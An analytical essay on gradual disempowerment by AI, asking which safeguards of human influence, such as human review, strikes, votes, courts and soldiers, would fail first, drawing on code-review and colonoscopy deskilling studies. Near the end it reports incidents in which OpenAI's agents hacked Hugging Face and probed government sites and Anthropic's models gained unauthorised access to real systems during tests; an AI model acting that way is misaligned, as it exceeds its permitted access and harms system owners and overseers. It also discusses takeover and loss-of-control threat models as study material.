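# Which protections for human influence would fail first in gradual disempowerment

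## Gradual disempowerment and the safeguards at stake

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental and possibly permanent loss of human influence over a society's main systems, such as its economy, government and culture, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues (2025) gave the idea its present form in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which they circulated in January 2025 and published that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that AI could improve in small steps, with no abrupt seizure of power, and still leave people unable to direct the institutions they live under. They regard such a loss as an existential catastrophe, an event that permanently destroys humanity's prospects even if people survive it.

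A safeguard is any arrangement, formal or not, that makes an economy, a state or a culture respond to what people want. Courts are safeguards, and so is a shop's need for customers, though nobody designed it. If AI weakens safeguards at different speeds, the early failures may decide whether people can still defend the rest.

### How it differs from a sudden takeover

In the better-known accounts of AI catastrophe, a system more capable than the people who run it seizes control in pursuit of goals they did not intend. It may hide those goals until it is strong enough to act on them, which researchers call scheming. The obvious defence is alignment, or building AI systems that do what their developers and users intend.

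Gradual disempowerment could happen even if that defence worked. *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction to the problem by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which every AI follows its instructions. A financial firm adopts an AI trading system that beats human traders, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. These early adopters do well, so their competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to go against its AI's advice, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. Government officials find that they do not understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. Signs of trouble may appear only after that, as the systems pursue measures of success that do not quite match what is good for people.

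The order in which safeguards fail matters a good deal in gradual disempowerment, because people would still have some means of defence after losing others. In a successful takeover, courts, elections and markets would presumably all fail together, so the order would hardly matter.

The two dangers can also combine. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that he thinks the most likely future is one where society is partly disempowered, and then alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens. If he is right, even a partial erosion of safeguards is dangerous, because society would face the crisis with fewer working checks.

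Tom Davidson, a researcher who works on the risk of AI-enabled coups, doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), he writes that the most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans in power. He knows of no version that avoids both, disempowers everyone and is about as plausible as a coup or a power-seeking AI. He makes a partial exception for a story in which AI systems are moderately misaligned but do not seek power, which he thinks deserves some consideration. His objection weakens the claim that *humanity* loses control, because the owner of an automated factory may lose nothing when the workers lose their bargaining power. It matters less to the question of which safeguards would fail, because a vote or a strike that no longer works is equally useless to most people whether an AI or a small group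 of owners has the power instead.

### The argument, step by step

80,000 Hours breaks Kulveit and colleagues' case into six claims. The first is that large societal systems today are roughly human-aligned, meaning they tend to produce what people want. 80,000 Hours grants that there are plenty of exceptions, such as wars and pollution, but points out that humanity has become far more numerous, richer and longer-lived under these systems.

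The whole argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of safeguard that are said to keep the systems that way. An explicit safeguard is a deliberate means of steering, such as voting, striking, suing or choosing what to buy. An implicit safeguard is the protection people have, whether or not anyone intends or notices it, because a system cannot run without their work, taxes, obedience or attention.

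Suppose a firm gives its office staff free coffee because it needs them, and they work better and stay longer when they have it. No law requires the coffee, and no employee voted for it. If software takes over the office's work, the firm no longer has a reason to buy coffee and stops, though nobody decided that people should go without. The former employees can still deliberately influence what the economy produces by buying coffee in a café, but they have lost the wages they used to pay for it.

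Duvenaud applies the same reasoning to governments. He says Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." In his account, liberal democracy spread through competition, since countries that educated their people and gave them political power built better armies and more productive economies. The argument depends heavily on this reading of history. If moral conviction or long habit mattered more than Duvenaud allows, states would go on respecting people for some time after they stopped needing them.

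Kulveit and colleagues expect societal systems to serve human interests less well as AI makes those systems less reliant on human labour and thinking. Competition drives the shift to AI, and part of AI's advantage may be that it pursues a given goal more ruthlessly than a person would. That can worsen existing faults. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a media company that already profits from holding people's attention might use AI to make its material more addictive.

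Explicit safeguards weaken along with implicit ones, because much of their force also depends on people being needed. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, and consumer choice steers production only if consumers have money. Voting depends less obviously on people being needed, and Duvenaud worries about it for a different reason. He expects voters to elect politicians for promising human oversight of AI, and competitive pressure to leave those politicians with no workable way to keep the promise.

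In that situation people would keep their formal influence, the authority that law or procedure gives them, but lose their effective influence, the ability to change outcomes in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, allows for this combination. This possibility is a reason for caution about any evidence that a safeguard has survived, because a country can go on holding elections and hearings long after they have stopped deciding much.

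The remaining claims are that trouble in one system may spread to others, as when powerful companies bend a government, and that people could end up permanently without control, or in the extreme case extinct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. It uses separate symbols for people's present influence and the outlook. *H*<sub>agency</sub> describes influence at the time of the assessment, from 0 for no meaningful human agency to 1 for strong effective influence. *Q*<sub>agency</sub> describes the outlook, and is low when the estimated probability of permanent loss, under the assumed conditions, is high. A society whose people had lost a great deal of influence but could still win it back might therefore have a low *H*<sub>agency</sub> and a high *Q*<sub>agency</sub>. Neither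 value is based on a measurement, and a single number doesn't show how influence is distributed among people.

Nobody can say with much confidence how likely the whole sequence is. Duvenaud estimates a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, but he also takes sudden loss of control very seriously, and his estimate does not isolate the gradual route. 80,000 Hours describes itself as very uncertain. One reason for doubt it lists is that advanced AI may help people deal with this risk once they have avoided the other risks AI poses. Duvenaud's answer is that even an AI that serves its own user perfectly does not end the competition between users, which he thinks causes the damage.

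Jedlička (2026) raises a deeper, sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it, such as political mobilisation by people who see what is happening. This criticism is fair, because the scenario has to run for years in full public view, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Duvenaud expects large-scale resistance, but he thinks that with perhaps 30 or 40 per cent of the population out of work and free to agitate, governments would restrict civil liberties in order to survive. Opposition could therefore save a safeguard or hasten its loss, and the general argument does not establish which.

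Disempowerment may begin before AI replaces people. The six claims are mostly about replacement, which suggests that people are safe as long as they keep their jobs. But *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in real life, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less faithfully than purely human work did, the economy and culture will begin to drift away from those values while people still have their jobs. This is a conjecture about society, not something the study observed. Still, it exposes a weakness in the idea of an implicit safeguard, because human participation protects people only if the participants bring their own judgement to the work.

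### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could stay well off while their share of influence shrinks, which is called relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms.

Duvenaud expects the relative kind to come first and to be pleasant. The cost of almost every good and service falls, and people enjoy their "luxury apartments", possibly for a long time, while a machine economy grows around them. The danger comes after that economy has doubled often enough to make some basic resource scarce again, perhaps land or energy. People then have to compete with machines for it. Their incomes may be higher than today's and still not keep up with the price of the space and power they need to stay alive.

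Wiblin raised the natural objection to Duvenaud that if humans own all the AI systems, the profits flow to humans, who become richer and in that sense more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied with the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly did not share in a vast new source of wealth, and as he understands it they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. The comparison shows that ownership and connections do not guarantee a share of new wealth, but it does not show that owners can end up destitute, as his argument requires. Duvenaud concedes this gap and says he has no decisive account of why people could not go on collecting a small rent forever.

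Opinions differ on whether relative disempowerment would be bad in itself. 80,000 Hours notes that some versions could look like a utopia, where benevolent AI systems manage society and people are happy. Either way, living standards would be a poor warning signal, because they could still be rising after most of the safeguards had stopped working.

### The safeguards that could fail

Kulveit and colleagues organise their argument around the economy, the state and culture. These categories are broad for asking which safeguards would fail first, since a state contains elections, courts and an army, which may fail at different times. Eight narrower safeguards are worth separating, and nearly all of them have an explicit and an implicit side.

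| Safeguard | How people use it deliberately | What others need from people |
|---|---|---|
| Review of decisions | Checking, changing or refusing what an AI system proposes | Judgement that the system lacks |
| Work and spending | Striking, resigning, choosing what to buy | Labour, and customers with money |
| Taxes | Demanding a say in return for payment | Revenue from wages and purchases |
| Votes | Removing a government | Cooperation with the government's rule |
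| Courts | Suing and appealing | Judges, lawyers and officials who carry out rulings |
| Armed forces | Refusing an unlawful order | Soldiers and police who will obey |
| Protest | Marching, blocking, disobeying | People who will go back to work |
| Culture | Choosing what to read, teach and believe | Human authors and human attention |

The economy, the state and culture could lose their alignment at different rates under this argument, but none of the six claims specifies which would go first. Duvenaud comes closest to an ordering when he remarks in passing that people might lose the contest for political power faster than the contest for land and energy. Nobody appears to have measured the order directly, so any ranking has to be inferred from how each safeguard works.

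The six claims are all about human influence, and none covers protections for AI systems themselves. Such protections are relevant because some AI systems might one day have moral standing, meaning that they would matter for their own sake and that people could wrong them. 80,000 Hours says that gradual disempowerment is hard to separate from the question of AI moral standing. An AI welfare protection, a rule or practice meant to prevent harm to an AI system for the system's own sake, would not obviously help people keep their influence, and one of Duvenaud's scenarios suggests that concern for AI systems could work against people. He imagines a small group of people living on an acre of land, and a government or a wider economy that has come to treat them as selfish because the same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings with what looks like a better moral claim to those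 resources.

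## What it means for a safeguard to fail first

The first safeguard to fail could mean the first to start weakening, the first to stop working, the first to weaken past the point where people can realistically restore it, or the first that a government formally abolishes. Two historians could therefore agree on every fact about a country's courts and elections but disagree about which failed first because they define failure differently.

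### Why the four senses give different orders

This example uses invented numbers for two hypothetical safeguards, A and B, whose strength can range from 0 to 100. A is at 100 in 2026 and loses 5 points a year. B stays at 100 until 2030 and then loses 20 points a year. Each stops working below 50. People can no longer restore A once it falls below 70, or B once it falls below 20.

A loses 30 points in six years and 50 in ten, while B loses 50 points in two and a half years and 80 in four.

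| Sense of "first" | Safeguard A | Safeguard B | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to weaken | 2026 | 2030 | A |
| Stops working | 2036 | Mid-2032 | B |
| Passes its point of no return | 2032 | 2034 | A |
| Formally abolished | No date | No date | The numbers do not settle it |

In 2033, A stands at 65 and still works, but nobody can restore it to full strength. B stands at 40 and has stopped working, but people could still restore it. An inspector who checked only whether each safeguard worked that year would pass A and give up on B, which would misdirect repair efforts. The best time to act was earlier. In 2031, B was falling four times as fast as A, but A had one year left before its point of no return and B had three, so a government able to repair only one at a time should have started with A.

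A safeguard could be past saving while it still works, because running it and rebuilding it take different resources. A court, for example, might have enough elderly judges to hear its cases but too few to train their successors.

The example gives no date for abolition because abolition is a decision, and a safeguard's rate of decline doesn't determine when someone will make it. A legislature might repeal B in 2035, long after B stopped working, or keep both safeguards in law forever. It might also abolish a safeguard that still works.

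The example is a simple decay model with thresholds, and nobody knows where the thresholds lie for real safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues' open research questions include the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Evidence about one sense of "first" cannot replace evidence about the others. For instance, the recorded order of democratic decline may show which institutions weakened first without showing which first became impossible to restore.

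### Formal and effective influence

A bill passed by the British Parliament becomes law only when the monarch agrees to it. According to the UK Parliament's glossary entry *Royal Assent*, the monarch still has the right to refuse, but the agreement is now a formality. The House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* dates the last refusal to 1708, when Queen Anne rejected a bill for settling the militia in Scotland.

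The royal veto is an unusually clear example of the difference between formal and effective influence, though it is not a safeguard, because it does not make the state answer to the public. The legal power has gone unused for more than three centuries, so it failed long ago if failure means no longer changing outcomes, but not if failure means being abolished.

Nobody can say exactly when the British monarch's power to refuse assent to a bill stopped working, because a power may go unused either because it no longer works or because its holder has had no reason to use it. Even the refusal of the Scottish Militia Bill in 1708 is poor evidence of the monarch's personal influence, since Queen Anne acted on the advice of ministers who feared that the militia would be disloyal while a hostile fleet was on its way to Scotland. Only another attempt at refusal would show whether the power still works,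 and a monarch who made one might lose the formal right as well.

Economists have studied how a person can keep the right to decide and lose control of the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a superior who has the right to choose a project and a subordinate who proposes one. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, which rises with the effort she puts in. The subordinate learns it with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her favourite. If only he is informed, she approves his proposal, because their interests overlap enough to make his choice better for her than a guess of her own. Her expected payoff, before the cost of her effort, is

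*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

where *B* is the profit from her favourite project and *α* is the fraction of that profit she can expect when he chooses.

The subordinate therefore has real authority, meaning effective control, in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases. Suppose, for illustration, that he is informed 90 per cent of the time. If she is informed half the time, he effectively decides 45 per cent of cases. If she takes on too much work and is informed only 10 per cent of the time, his share rises to 81 per cent, although her legal rights have not changed. How much she loses depends on *α*. If the subordinate wants nearly what she wants, she loses little by approving blindly.

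Aghion and Tirole identify several causes that move real authority to a subordinate, including overload, urgent decisions and oversight divided among several superiors. An AI adviser could fill the subordinate's role and be better informed than any employee. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between real and formal authority to AI systems that support managers' decisions: a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while the managers keep formal sign-off. A required human checkpoint may not prevent this. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) warns that such checkpoints can become a formality, particularly when people tend to defer to a machine's output (automation bias). The person at the checkpoint may then take the blame for results they could not realistically control.

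### The point of no return

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior can always reverse her subordinate's decision, and she can recover real authority by informing herself. She has lost influence but kept the means of restoring it, so her loss is not permanent in the sense that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses. On the gradual route it describes, people first transfer important authority to AI, then their influence erodes, and finally they lose the realistic means of getting it back. Each step needs its own evidence. Anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain why people would remain unable to recover their influence. Heavy dependence on AI is not enough to establish this, and neither is a failure to recover by a particular date.

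An organisation may have the legal right to withdraw authority from an AI system, and physical access to the machines, but be unable to do so in practice because it has no other way to run the services that depend on them. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, independent fallback systems, staff who still have the expertise and tested procedures for switching over can make withdrawal less disruptive.

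*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests how people might lose the ability to recover their influence. It concerns government after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. In its account, institutions come to see human deliberation as a slow and expensive bottleneck, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the ability to make those decisions, and eventually the ability to contest them. The early steps are plausible, but the last is harder to accept as a general rule, because people can relearn a lost skill with effort if they have teachers and some reason to try.

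In that account, as in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people lose influence before they lose the means of restoring it, which is how B fails in the example. The reverse order is also possible. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the date to worry about is when people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly, which might be years before any AI holds political control. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow AI down or keep it out of positions of power. In another, AI persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that governments will not take the risk seriously.

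Kokotajlo writes about AI takeover as a whole, so his reasoning applies to a single safeguard only if that safeguard has its own threshold. He also allows that people might take several years to lose influence, and that this loss may already have begun. A range of years would describe such a loss better than a single date.

### Five features that should make a safeguard fail early

Five features seem likely to make a safeguard fail sooner. The list is this report's own inference from the mechanisms already described, and nobody has tested it.

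- The human contribution is easy to replace. People lose leverage, the ability to withhold something another party needs or to impose a cost on it, when a machine can supply the same thing.
- Keeping the safeguard is costly. Kulveit and colleagues observe that limits on AI often sacrifice some of its value, and that the incentive to get round a limit grows with the value it sacrifices.
- Its loss is hard to see. A superior who studies a proposal and one who approves it blindly leave the same signature on the page.
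- No law entrenches it. A manager can end an office custom in an afternoon, whereas a constitutional right usually takes a public and difficult procedure to remove.
- Someone strong gains from its removal. Companies that build AI have a financial reason to oppose some regulation, for example, and a government might prefer AI systems to officials who can challenge it out of personal conviction.

These features affect different senses of "first". Easy replacement and high cost should mainly determine when a safeguard starts to weaken and how fast it declines. A loss that is hard to see leaves people less time to respond, so it matters most for when the safeguard passes the point of no return. Legal entrenchment delays abolition but may do little to preserve effective influence, as the royal veto shows. A powerful opponent can speed up any of the four.

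A safeguard with all five features should fail before one that has none. A manager's sign-off on a firm's routine decisions could easily have all five: software can do the checking, the delay costs money, nobody outside the firm notices a careless approval, no law requires it, and the owners profit from dropping it. Most comparisons are less clear. A ruler may gain a great deal by replacing soldiers who could refuse an order, but soldiers are harder to replace than a manager's sign-off, and the public would probably notice. The list does not weight the features, so it cannot be used to rank every pair of safeguards.

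### Why the order may differ between places

Countries start with different safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments rely largely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Taxpayers in those states already have little leverage. Citizens of a dictatorship may have no meaningful vote to lose, but the government still needs people to staff its police and army, so the ability of police and soldiers to refuse orders may be the most important check left.

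AI will not arrive everywhere at the same speed. Jedlička lists "cross-regime divergence and multi-speed diffusion" among the social mechanisms that he thinks gradual scenarios neglect. He expects societies to interpret AI differently and act on those interpretations, so that developments branch or even reverse. If he is right, one country could be restoring a safeguard that its neighbour is abolishing.

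Sectors within a country could differ just as much, so there may be no single year in which human review fails. A trading firm may have seconds to act, while a court may have months. Aghion and Tirole's point about urgency implies that human review would lose effect sooner at the trading firm, even if both adopted equally capable AI on the same day.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up part of AI's economic benefit to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. Competition from those economies could then put pressure on safeguards that voters elsewhere had chosen to keep.

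### Safeguards that may have no rank

Part of the difficulty is the idea of control itself. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that it always depends on who is in control and at what level. A family that lets an AI assistant choose every item in its shopping basket, but still decides its own budget and diet, has given up control only at the lower level. Whether its consumer choice has failed depends on the level in question, and the answer may be different for a family that cannot afford to change assistants.

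A safeguard can also fail in part. Chin and colleagues divide the pursuit of a goal into sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Voters might keep the power to remove a government but lose any reliable way to find out what it has done. Observers could then reasonably disagree about whether the vote still works.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they depend on the same communications, institutions or sources of information. If journalists, judges and voters all relied on one AI system to establish the facts, a fault in that system could make all three fail as safeguards at once, and there would be little point in asking which failed first.

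Another problem with the worked example is that its scale has no common unit in which a vote at 50 equals a wage at 50. Dates are easier to compare than levels, because we can tell whether votes stopped changing governments before strikes stopped influencing employers. Someone still has to decide in advance what would count as failure for each.

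## Human review, expertise and voluntary commitments

Human review of AI work has most of the five features that should make a safeguard fail early. The argument that it will fail early is that review takes time, which puts a company at a disadvantage to rivals that skip the check and can ship sooner. People also lose skills they stop practising, so reviewers would keep approving work after losing much of their ability to find errors.

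Human review protects people only if the reviewer can notice a serious error and stop it. Counting approvals doesn't measure either ability, so the useful evidence comes from settings where researchers could observe how people reviewed, as well as whether they did.

### From delegation to dependence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes where these premises might lead. Firms first use AI to write emails and handle administration. Competition then pushes them to let it guide decisions. Later, AI systems run departments and supply chains too large for any person to manage, and firms need still more AI to keep up with the pace AI has set. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse, and no army can give it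 up without falling behind its rivals.

Hendrycks and colleagues give no data for this path, and their comparison with power grids reveals a gap in the argument. A modern country cannot switch off its grid without enormous harm, but people still control the grid because engineers understand it and can repair and redesign it. People who depend on a system lose control of it only if they also lose the expertise to direct it. The argument therefore relies heavily on the premise that people will lose this expertise, which is the premise with the most disputed evidence.

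### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies record who reviewed each code change, so the first premise is fairly easy to examine. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally check before anyone merges it into the shared code.

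The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. For the 564 developers with at least three active months, the researchers compared each person's output before and after starting to use AI. To account for company-wide trends, they also looked at colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI adoption may not explain all of the increase. The researchers' main estimate is that using AI multiplied an individual developer's output by 1.46, though they are more confident in the direction of this effect than its size.

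| Measure | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

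The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. People did not review less in total. If the figures for volume and coverage share a starting point, the number of pull requests that received a written comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

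A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it and found nothing to add. He and colleagues also found that, after the target was announced, pull requests labelled as AI-authored drew about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable ones by the same developers, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging, so these reviewers were not simply approving AI's work without scrutiny. Human review coverage fell because there was too much code for the reviewers to handle and the company sent more of it to automated review and, late in the study, to automatic approval.

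The merge rate fell only slightly, as did the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, known as reverts. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. He and colleagues caution that such measures miss defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, and that a growing volume of work dilutes the share of reverts. The figures are also hard to use for judging human review, because somebody has to notice a fault before anybody reverts it. The revert rate could stay flat because developers had become worse at noticing faults. A better test would plant known errors in pull requests and count how many the reviewers caught.

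The case supports the premise that review takes time, and it shows that approvals continued as scrutiny declined. It is weaker evidence about competition, because the immediate pressure came from an executive's target. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so the researchers regard its productivity gains as an upper bound for the industry.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. These are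 Anthropic's figures about its own product, and they do not measure how closely people still read the code.

Anthropic's training process offers more direct evidence of strained review. AI developers train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in artificial environments and earns rewards for success. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that by spring 2026 the company was producing these environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and a person judged each one. In some cases, reviewers with the authority to act dismissed the flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

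The same episode shows that a company can repair weakened review if it is willing to stop work. In April Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments, and it reinstated those environments only after fixing them.

### Whether unused skill decays

Colonoscopy is a useful test of the third premise because the same doctors sometimes work with AI and sometimes without it. The doctor inspects the bowel through a camera, and the AI marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system in late 2021 (design and results summarised in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The study covered only procedures performed without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction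 and 648 in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4 per cent of procedures, down from 28.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). However, the number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed, and the study was observational. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed and that the study does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. Its search found no other study with direct evidence on what happens to clinicians' skill after they have used AI.

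A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

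| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between doctors but not between patients, the inexperienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 1.03 times those in the first, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.34. They may therefore have become modestly worse or better at finding polyps, especially since three of these seven doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

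The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they performed the unaided procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Polish situation is closer to ordinary human review, in which people work alongside AI every day, while the Norwegian trial is better evidence of whether those people could recover their skills. If they could, individual skill is not yet close to being lost permanently.

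AI can also interfere with review by directing attention to the wrong things. In a three-year Japanese colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI held up well. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a comment on that study, notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in procedures without AI. One explanation it offers is that the system distracts doctors with trivial growths.

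Some doctors see less cause for alarm. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people who practise one task less may put their attention to better use elsewhere. They consider this unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend scheduled work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied to their critics in the same journal that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

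In the longer term, new staff may never acquire the skill. The little evidence from colonoscopy is mildly reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, reported better quality measures in later procedures after training with AI. But in all these studies the doctor still performed the examination. Reviewers who see only an AI system's finished output get less practice, so their skills might decay faster.

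### AI as a second reviewer

AI can speed up checking as well as production, which weakens the first premise. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before they reached users. That is a substantial gain, because Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs.

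Academic peer review faces a similar surge in material. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) predicts that AI will eventually both write and review papers, because it produces text faster than people can read it. The evidence so far favours a mixture of human and AI reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, found that 81.8 per cent of the points raised only by AI were correct. But AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for human reviewers. Adding AI reviewers therefore brings less independent scrutiny than adding people, and the AI reviewers may all miss the same error.

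People who have received AI reviews also report both benefits and omissions. In a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, 53.9 per cent of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful, while 49.4 per cent said the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026).

Catching more errors does not necessarily preserve human influence. An AI reviewer can find more bugs than a tired engineer, but the company can still end up with nobody who understands the code well enough to refuse a change. People keep more control if they set the standards the AI reviewer applies and regularly test its judgement against their own, but that takes time and skill.

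### What liability and law can hold in place

A firm that must pay for its mistakes has a reason to keep competent reviewers, at least while mistakes are common. Suppose a review costs $50 and catches every error, and each error would cost the firm $10,000. If the AI errs in one decision in 100, review saves an average of $100 per decision and is worth paying for. If the error rate falls to one in 1,000, review saves an average of $10 and the firm does better without it. Liability could therefore stop protecting human review because AI had improved, even if the remaining errors were ones that only a person would notice.

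The law can require human review even when it is unprofitable. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. On paper, these articles require people to keep effective influence over the system, and merely signing off on its output would not be enough.

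The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first of them had been due to apply on 2 August 2026. The 2028 date is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would probably include colonoscopy systems.

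The postponed duty may still prove effective, but the delay shows that lawmakers can weaken a legal safeguard before it takes effect, while firms are settling how they will use AI. The duty also leaves out most ordinary code review, which falls outside the high-risk categories. The Act doesn't specify how many cases one person may oversee or what share of errors that person must catch. Without some measure of this kind, a regulator could struggle to distinguish an attentive overseer from one who approves everything. The separate audits that van de Sande and colleagues propose for hospitals would provide one.

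### Developers' promises to pause

An AI developer's promise to stop if its models become too dangerous is another safeguard that might fail early under competition. The promise is expensive to keep, no law requires the developer to keep it, and the developer can gain by dropping it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

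Six months later, both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI disclosed that they had paused some training. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported OpenAI's announcement on 18 August, which came after OpenAI's own agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In a statement that month, OpenAI said a significant number of workloads involving its Astra models would remain paused until they met stricter security requirements.

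Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It applied to the riskier training environments, most of which the company had restarted by 31 August. According to a company statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the purpose was to gain time for real-time monitoring and more secure test environments.

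Anthropic had dropped a formal commitment and then did part of what the commitment was for. The British royal veto, by contrast, is a formal power that no longer changes anything. The pauses are evidence that competition doesn't make restraint impossible, but they don't show that a company would stop alone. Both companies acted after embarrassing incidents, for limited periods, and at about the same time, so neither gave the other much of an advantage. The pledge Anthropic dropped would have mattered most in the harder case, where one company has to stop while its rivals continue.

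A later pause by OpenAI looks like a bigger sacrifice. In late September it stopped training its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). The company still decides when that condition is met.

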